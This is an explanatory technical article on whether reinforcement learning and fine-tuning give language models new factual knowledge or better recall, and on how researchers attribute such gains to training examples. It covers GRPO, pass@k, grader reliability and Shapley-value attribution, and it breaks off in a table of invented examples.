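# Tracing gains in a language model's factual accuracy to the training examples behind them

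## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tests of factual accuracy

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers train such a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most data, a very large collection of documents on a wide range of subjects. In later, shorter stages, developers train the model on examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions.

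After one of these shorter stages, a model often answers a larger share of factual questions correctly. This increase is the factual gain. If the stage used 10,000 questions, the accuracy figure does not show whether the gain came from all of them or from a few hundred, or whether some lowered accuracy while others raised it. Data attribution is research into which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. It has to start from how training on an example changes the model and how researchers count an answer as correct.

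### Weights, gradients and the probability of an answer

A model's weights are the numbers that training changes. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights to answer factual questions. Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position in a pretraining document, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the document. It is 0.7 if that probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

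The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of text. A sentence about a scientific award slightly changes a huge number of weights at once, and the next sentence, on an unrelated subject, changes the same weights again, so no step stores a fact in a place of its own.

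A trained model gives a probability to any answer, right or wrong. Take the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", to which the correct answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose the name consists of two tokens, that the model gives "Michio" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, and that it gives "Sugeno" a probability of 0.6 once "Michio" stands there. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.06. In general, for a question *x* and an answer *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on,

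$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the weights. (The numbers for Sugeno are invented.) Some other name may well have a higher probability than 0.06, in which case the model will usually give that name instead. The correct answer is still there among the things the model could write.

### Four ways to train on questions and answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out a single formula for the update that each of the common methods makes. In slightly simplified form it is

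$$\text{update} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make a token of the answer more probable. The coefficient *c* sets the strength of the update in that direction, and a negative *c* reverses the direction. The methods differ in who writes the answer *y* and in the value of *c*.

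In **supervised fine-tuning**, people write the answers or a dataset supplies them, and the coefficient is 1 for every token. For factual questions, this means lowering the negative log-probability of the reference answer, which is how *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) defines its version. The method uses no wrong answers, so they lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Training raises the probability of "Michio Sugeno" even if the model had no chance of producing that name beforehand.

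In **rejection fine-tuning**, the model writes training examples in place of a human author. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had a fine-tuned model write up to 100 solutions to each mathematics problem in its training set. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, removed near-duplicates, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the remaining solutions and the original ones. Wrong answers are removed before any update, so they do not affect the weights. For facts, Yang and colleagues ran the procedure in rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model answers every question five times, and the program randomly picks one correct answer per question to train on. It skips any question that has no correct answer in that round.

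Wrong answers enter with **direct preference optimisation**, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers that a fine-tuned model has written and that human raters have compared. Write *y*₊ for the preferred answer and *y*₋ for the other. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

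where *p*ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and it does so more strongly when the model, measured against the frozen copy, ranks the pair the wrong way round. Factual questions need no human raters, since a reference answer exists. Yang and colleagues took the dataset's own answer as the preferred one. For the rejected one they sampled 16 answers from the untrained model and chose the most frequent mistake. Their pairs therefore mix two authors, and they stay fixed while the model changes.

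In **reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward**, the model generates the answers it trains on, and keeps generating new ones as its weights change. The model samples several answers to a question. A grader compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The update makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Each sampled and scored answer is called a rollout.

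In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains directly on the words "Michio Sugeno". In reinforcement learning, only the grader receives the reference answer, so the model trains on those words only if it writes them itself. Until then, the reward on that question cannot specifically reinforce the name. Updates on other questions may still make the name more or less probable, because the model uses the same weights for every question.

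### The advantage in GRPO

A reward of 1 needs a standard of comparison. If the model almost always answers a question correctly, another correct answer is no reason for a large change. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* replaces that network with a simple comparison inside a group of rollouts for the same question, and calls the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*G, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the standard deviation *s* of the group's rewards:

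$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Every token of the rollout has this number as its coefficient. Yang and colleagues use groups of five, so a right-or-wrong reward allows only six cases, from zero to five correct rollouts. The standard deviation here divides by the number of rollouts; some programs divide by one less, which makes the coefficients slightly smaller.

| Correct answers in a group of five | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
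|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

A lone correct answer gets four times the advantage of a correct answer grouped with three other correct ones. Part of this comes from subtracting the mean reward, and part from dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a group that is nearly all correct or nearly all wrong has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes the advantage larger. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer's advantage would be 3.87. Ma and Hewitt only subtract the mean, so a lone correct answer in a group of five would get an advantage of 0.8 under a reward of 1 or 0.

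The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for attribution. If all five answers are right, or all five wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no reward signal. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, which makes the advantage zero. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and samples more questions until the batch contains only groups with mixed results.

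However, a question that gives no signal on one pass can give one on a later pass, because the model has changed by the time it answers again. Yang and colleagues make eight passes through their training questions, with five rollouts per question on each pass, so the model attempts every question 40 times.

Two other parts of the GRPO objective affect how fast a rare answer can become common. One is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. It also applies to unanimous groups, so their gradient may not be zero even though their rewards contribute nothing. The other is a clip, which limits how far the objective rewards changing a token's probability before the model samples new answers. *DAPO* calculates that with the usual setting of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability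 can reach. *DAPO* raises the upper limit for this reason. The clip matters little when a program makes a single update after each round of sampling, because the model has hardly changed by then.

### Asking a model for facts from memory

Most tests of factual accuracy use closed-book question answering, a term that appears in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). The model receives the question without a search engine or an article that contains the answer, so any correct answer has to come from its weights. Researchers differ on whether the model may reason in writing first. Ma and Hewitt train a model to do so, while Yang and colleagues instruct theirs to reply as briefly as possible, with a single name or other entity. Yang and colleagues forbid reasoning because they want to study recall, and a model that writes several sentences before it answers could improve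 by reasoning better.

The score also depends on how researchers choose tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the invented example above, if "Geoffrey" had a probability of 0.3 as the first token and "Michio" 0.1, greedy decoding would start with "Geoffrey", and the model would fail the question every time. Greedy decoding is repeatable in principle, but the software may produce different outputs when the batch size changes. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes fixing the batch size at 128 for that reason.

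Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, so the model in the example would write "Michio Sugeno" in about 6 answers out of 100. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens more strongly, and temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

Pass@k measures what repeated sampling can reach. A question counts as solved if at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With a probability of 0.06 for each sample, the chance of solving the Rosenblatt question is 6 per cent for one sample, 63 per cent for 16 and 98 per cent for 64. Researchers do not know the true probability, and estimating it from a few samples and putting it into the formula for repeated chances gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models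 Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number *n* of samples, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of *k* among the *n* would include one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all questions. A high pass@64 does not make a model useful to someone who asks once, since only a person who already has the answer could pick the right sample out of 64. What it measures is how much the model can produce at all. Accessibility, the number of correct answers among 128 samples drawn before reinforcement learning, is a count of the same kind for a single question.

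Both training and testing then need a way to decide whether an answer is correct. Comparing the text of the answer with a reference takes little compute, but it can mark a correct answer such as "Prof. Sugeno" as wrong because the reference words it differently. Yang and colleagues instead use a second, larger language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing, both for the rewards in training and for the final test.

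### Four sets of questions

Four public question sets recur in this research. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia, such as "when was the last time anyone was on the moon" (December 1972). TriviaQA collects quiz questions on subjects including history, science and entertainment, such as "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" (Sinclair Lewis). Both sets originally came with documents to consult, which closed-book tests leave out.

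PopQA has about 14,000 questions and comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). It focuses on long-tail facts, which appear in few pretraining documents. One question is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the correct answer is "politician".

The Rosenblatt question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 deliberately hard questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and kept it only if at least one was wrong. A second person then had to reach the same reference answer independently. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model can decline to answer without being marked incorrect. The factual gain counts correct answers as a share of all questions, so declining earns no more than a wrong answer.

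Researchers divide each set into training questions and test questions. Two people can ask Google the same thing in different words, so a random division may put one version in training and the other in the test. Yang and colleagues search for such pairs by comparing numerical representations of the questions, have a language model check the candidates, and delete every test question that asks for the same fact as a training question. This reduces the Natural Questions test from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The remaining held-out questions are about facts that no example in the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data asks about or states.

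## Three sources of a gain in factual accuracy

Suppose a model fails the Rosenblatt question before a stage of training and passes it afterwards. Its score rises by one question, and the gain could have any of three sources. It is new knowledge if the weights held no link between the award and Michio Sugeno until training added one. It is improved recall if the weights already held the link, but the model gave some other name a higher probability until training reversed the order. The third possibility is that training changed only the answer form, meaning the wording, length or level of detail. For example, the model may have answered "Sugeno" before training when the grader required the full name.

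Researchers can check each explanation separately. They can delete every test question about a fact in the training data, so that learning those facts cannot raise the score. They can compute pass@k before and after training to see whether the correct answers were already among the model's samples. And they can have people regrade the old and new answers, accepting any wording that states the fact. Yang and colleagues ran all three checks on the same group of models, but people regraded only 200 answers, to test how reliable the automatic judge was.

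### Reinforcement learning against three other methods

The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. Yang and colleagues trained them on 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA. The models answered without written reasoning, and the test used greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that each version answered correctly.

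| Model | Question set | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama | PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama | SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| OLMo | TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
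| OLMo | Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| OLMo | PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| OLMo | SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

With SimpleQA excluded, reinforcement learning ranks first in all nine rows, with an average factual gain of 10 points. On Natural Questions it gains 13 to 16 points, while no other method gains more than 7. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, gives almost the same results there as GRPO. Larger models also improve, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model scores about as well as the 72-billion-weight model did before its own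 training with the method.

Yang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lead to two features that only it combines: training on the model's own current answers and learning from the wrong ones. PopQA fits this account less well. The lead over supervised fine-tuning there is 1.9 points for Llama, 1.7 for OLMo and 0.2 for Qwen (about 17 of 8,689 questions). Supervised fine-tuning alone achieves 73 to 96 per cent of the gain. This may be because PopQA builds its questions from templates, such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?". A model can score better on this template by learning that "politician" is a common answer, even if it recalls nothing about Rankin.

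No method helps on SimpleQA. After reinforcement learning, Llama answers about 15 fewer of the 2,192 questions correctly and OLMo about 17 more, changes too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low starting accuracy, since a model that almost never answers correctly almost never receives a reward. SimpleQA also had the smallest training set, a fifth the size of the one for Natural Questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

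### Facts that no training question asks about

Removing overlapping questions is the most direct check on new knowledge. Yang and colleagues dropped 310 test questions from Natural Questions, 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, and 322 of 9,011 from PopQA. The gains in the table are for the remaining questions.

It is hard to see how the model could gain new knowledge about those questions, because it never trains on their reference answers and all its rewards concern other facts. A lucky guess on a training question can still teach the model that answer, so gains on the training questions may involve new knowledge.

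However, the filter can miss related questions because it treats two questions as different facts if they share only an answer or only a subject. In an example from the checking model's instructions, a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter series stays in the test even if a training question asks which author created Hermione Granger. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" on the training question could plausibly make the model more likely to give that name on the test question. Pairs with a similarity score below 0.8 also pass the filter, because the checking model never receives them. Deleting the pairs with a shared answer or subject as well, then scoring the rest again, would show how much of the gain depends on them.

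### Correct answers move up the ranking

If the gain comes from improved recall, the model should already have been able to produce the answers it now gets right. Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each model failed before reinforcement learning and grouped them by accessibility. They then measured the repair rate, the share of each group that the trained model answered correctly with greedy decoding.

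The rate rises steeply with accessibility. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning repaired about 52 per cent of questions where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, and about 84 per cent where 65 or more were. Even where none of the samples was correct, it repaired 6 to 13 per cent. The pattern is the same on TriviaQA.

An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is absent from 128 samples about 28 per cent of the time, so a count of zero does not mean a probability of zero. Some repairs in the zero-count group may also be lucky guesses, and the repair rate under supervised fine-tuning would be a useful comparison. It is odd that greedy decoding failed questions on which more than half of the samples were correct. The correct samples may have used several wordings, each starting with a less likely token than the wrong answer did, or the judge may have rejected one wording of the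 right fact and accepted others. Repairs of that sort come more from a change in the form of the answer than from better recall.

Pass@k shows the same pattern across the whole test. With one or two samples, the trained models do as well as the untrained ones do with 16 or 32. They stay ahead up to 64 samples, but the gap then narrows and nearly closes at *k* = 256. Yang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers the model could already produce. By contrast, returning the most frequent of 32 sampled answers scored only slightly above greedy decoding, because the most frequent answer is usually the same wrong one that greedy decoding gives.

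The curves nearly meet, but this is weaker evidence against new knowledge than the filter is, partly because pass@256 also counts correct guesses. Suppose a model that doesn't know the fact picks at random among 20 possible countries. Each sample has a 5 per cent chance of being right, so 64 samples will include the right country 96 per cent of the time. The curves are also averages, so they could be equally high even if some questions became answerable within 256 samples and others stopped being so.

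### Facts in the weights that sampling misses

Sampling can also understate the knowledge stored in a model's weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for this hidden knowledge with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and scored every distinct answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and answer.

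For each question *q* they then formed every pair of a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score *S*:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

where Ω is the set of pairs. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of the eight correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

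Across all questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method using output probabilities. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The weights may therefore contain some facts that never appear in the model's sampled answers. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it when answering.

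The same experiment gives reason not to read too much into a correct sample. Always picking a correct answer from the 1,000 samples when there was one would score 44 per cent on average. The probe's choices scored 24 per cent, and greedy decoding scored 21 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that one reason the probe missed so many correct samples is that the model was guessing.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only a model's outputs to measure whether it had stored a fact. They gave the model a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, including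 two that asked for the subject instead of the object.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of the time, stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning. Smaller models lack more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor recalled fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion. The models that Yang and colleagues trained are between these sizes, and many of their remaining errors may therefore involve facts they never stored, which better recall could not correct.

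### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can raise accuracy without changing the weights, so new knowledge cannot explain the improvement. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions that need only one fact and no deduction. Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model and question set, and the gap often widened as the number of samples rose to the limit of 100. Pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA.

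A lasting gap at large *k* therefore does not prove that a model has gained new knowledge, since these curves come from identical weights. The nearly meeting curves in Yang and colleagues' work also do not show the limit of the knowledge stored in the weights, because those models had to answer immediately.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the SimpleQA subset rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with this filler. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens brought no further gain.

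The content of the reasoning matters as well. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but correctly once it had the names of the first nine. Invented facts lower accuracy, however. On the SimpleQA subset, 41 per cent of answers were correct when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 26 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

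Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the strongest models stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they did not store. One would expect this difference if reasoning mainly helps recall.

Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to improve this kind of reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format. Accuracy, allowing for differences in wording, rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on TriviaQA and from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on Natural Questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by the original model raised accuracy to only 63.8 per cent on TriviaQA and 31.5 per cent on Natural Questions.

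Training did not visibly improve the model's reasoning. In examples from Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, the trained model often answers sooner. When asked whose first works appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. A more lenient grader could not account for this change, because the two answers name different people.

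### What the grader accepts

Much of the gain that Ma and Hewitt measured under a strict grader came from the model putting its answers in the expected form. TriviaQA accuracy rose by 27.1 points under exact match, which requires the answer to agree with a reference after minor clean-up. It rose by 9.9 points under their more tolerant measure, which extracts the answer and then checks whether it contains the reference. The two measures differed by 23.6 points before training, because the model often gave the right fact in the wrong form, and by 6.4 points afterward.

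Yang and colleagues graded with a language model partly to avoid this problem. They also tried exact match as the training reward, with much smaller gains on Natural Questions:

| Model | Before training | Exact-match reward | Judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.2 | 32.1 | 46.4 |
| OLMo | 22.8 | 24.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen | 21.4 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

Their explanation is that reward is sparser under exact match, because many more groups of rollouts contain no success. This is plausible given that Ma and Hewitt's model, before training, scored 6.0 per cent on Natural Questions under exact match and 30.7 per cent under the tolerant measure. But sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, where rewards start out very rare, and still recovered most of the full gain.

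The gain could instead come from the form of the answers. The same judge gave the rewards and graded the test, so a model could score higher by learning the wording and level of detail that this judge accepts. With exact-match rewards, a model can learn wording that earns little credit on a tolerant test. If four of five rollouts name the right person but only one matches the reference text, GRPO reinforces that one and makes the other three correct answers less likely, along with the wrong one. People could separate these explanations by grading answers from both trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

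The reliability check on the judge allows a rough estimate of how much form contributes to the gain. People graded 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it, split evenly between Llama and Qwen and between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues report how often each judge agreed with the human graders, and the totals below add up those counts.

| Grader | Accepted before, of 100 | Accepted after, of 100 | Difference |
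|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge used in training | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that no judge accepted an answer that people rejected, which is evidence against the models having learned to fool the judge. However, the training judge wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before reinforcement learning and 5 afterwards. Those 6 answers account for the whole difference between the 14-point gain under the judge's grading and the 8-point gain under human grading. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models write more definite answers, which are easier to grade. This would be a change in the form of the answers.

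These estimates are imprecise because each stage has only 100 answers. If the two sets are independent samples, the 95 per cent margin on the gain under human grading is about 13 points either way, so these 200 answers alone cannot establish that people would see a gain. The full tests are far larger. A rough correction is to assume that the judge misses correct Llama answers to Natural Questions at the same rates as in the sample. Llama's accuracy would then rise from about 37.5 to 50.3 per cent, a gain of 13 points instead of the judge's 16. On that assumption, answer form explains about a fifth of the gain.

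### The dispute over the base model's limits

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve mathematics and programming problems that the base model, the version before this training, could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k curves in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds, in one case by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, but reduces the range of problems the model can solve.

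Correct answers could also be guesses here, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models could solve. For 24 of 25 of these problems, the base model had produced at least one sound derivation. This check doesn't work when the answer is only a name, because a guessed "Michio Sugeno" looks the same as a recalled one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model has gained nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is one in eight, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of the model's answers. When the researchers trained only on problems with no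 success in eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult test sets rose above the base model's. Such problems can still change the weights because a wrong answer has a reward of −1 in the paper's formulation. Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems through ordinary training and found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable.

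*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) likewise tries to reconcile shrinkage and expansion, with a two-stage account of how training shifts probability.

Another reply, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), questions whether the curves really cross. Yang, a statistician who had no part in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested nine public models and found no crossing that survived correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length had distorted some comparisons, because base models write longer solutions and reach the limit more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two models of 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model at large *k*, while two of 7 billion showed no clear loss. *What Broke & Why* cites a fall from 0.667 to 0.633 at *k* = 64 as evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens, though that would be a difference of one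 problem in a test of 30.

The factual results fit neither side exactly. The advantage from reinforcement learning mostly disappears at large *k*, but Yang and colleagues report no general fall below the base model at up to 256 samples. Length limits hardly matter when the answer is one name, and the Natural Questions test has 3,300 questions. The trained model could still fall behind the base model at larger *k*, since in the statistician's own training runs on mathematics the GRPO models fell behind only at about *k* = 200. Falling behind would also mean something different for facts than for mathematics, because a model can solve a new mathematics problem by combining familiar steps but cannot derive the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award that way.

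The same statistical work found that a loss at large *k* can come from a small minority of problems. Two competition problems each had 14 correct answers in 128 attempts before training. Afterwards, one had 105 and the other had none. In most such failures, the trained model kept returning to one wrong answer. In the factual experiments, training repaired about 52 per cent of questions at a similar level of accessibility, and the rest still failed with greedy decoding. Sampling the questions that still failed again after training would show how many correct answers had become more likely without becoming the model's top answer, and how many had disappeared.

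## What it means for a training example to cause a gain

Someone who asks which examples caused a rise in accuracy during a stage of training may be asking one of four questions: how much accuracy the model would lose if an example had been missing, how much it would gain from that example alone, how much the example adds on average over all the combinations of other examples it could join, or whether the example states the fact that the model now gets right. These questions can have different examples as their answers.

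### Four definitions

*D* is the full training data, and *V*(*S*) is the accuracy of a model after training on a subset *S* of *D*. The accuracy before this stage is *V*(∅), so the factual gain is *V*(*D*) − *V*(∅).

To measure the effect of **removal**, researchers train once on everything and once without *S*, and take the difference, *V*(*D*) − *V*(*D* \ *S*). Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call this difference the influence of *S*. They train both models for the same number of steps, so the remaining examples take the place of *S*. The experiments in *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for large datasets, instead delete the example from its batch without replacing it. The choice hardly matters for a single example, but if *S* is half the data, deleting without replacement gives the second model only half as much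 training.

**Training alone** starts from the other end and measures *V*(*S*) − *V*(∅). Dividing by the full gain gives the recovered gain, which Yang and colleagues use to compare groups of questions:

$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{V(S) - V(\varnothing)}{V(D) - V(\varnothing)}.$$

The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the examples one at a time in a random order, training a new model after each addition, and crediting each example with the change in accuracy when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For *n* examples, this equals

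$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The Shapley value averages an example's contribution over every order in which the training examples could be added. That contribution is the gain from training on the example alone when it comes first, and the accuracy lost by removing it from the full training set when it comes last.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions. An example that never changes the score gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and if the score is the sum of two other scores, each example's value is the sum of its values under those two. Measuring an example's value by removing it, or by training on it alone, also satisfies all three conditions, contrary to their claim that only the Shapley value does, up to a constant factor. The Shapley value differs from these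 two measures in that the values of all the examples add up to the full gain.

The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data. For 10,000 questions, the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples, and stop adding examples once accuracy is close to its level on the full data. Calculating values for whole groups of examples takes far fewer training runs. Three groups have eight subsets, and the empty one needs no training, so seven runs give the exact values.

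In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) describe **fact tracing** as finding the examples that taught a model to assert a fact. It does not require any retraining. To test fact-tracing methods, they matched about 31,000 factual statements with encyclopedia sentences that express the same fact. Each statement had 83 matching examples on average, with versions of a sentence that hide different words counted separately. Although "taught" implies cause, a sentence counts as a match if it states the fact, whether or not training on it changed the model.

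### Two groups of examples

Several different figures can correctly describe how much one group of training examples contributed to a gain. Suppose that training on either group A or group B alone raises accuracy by 8 points, and training on both raises it by 10. Removing A lowers accuracy by only 2 points, because B still provides 8. Yet A alone recovers 80 per cent of the gain. A's Shapley value is 5 points, the average of the 8 it adds when it comes first and the 2 it adds when it comes second.

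The table adds two other invented cases with the same total gain. In every row, B has the same values as A.

| How the groups relate | A alone | B alone | Both | Cost of removing A | Recovered gain of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 5 |
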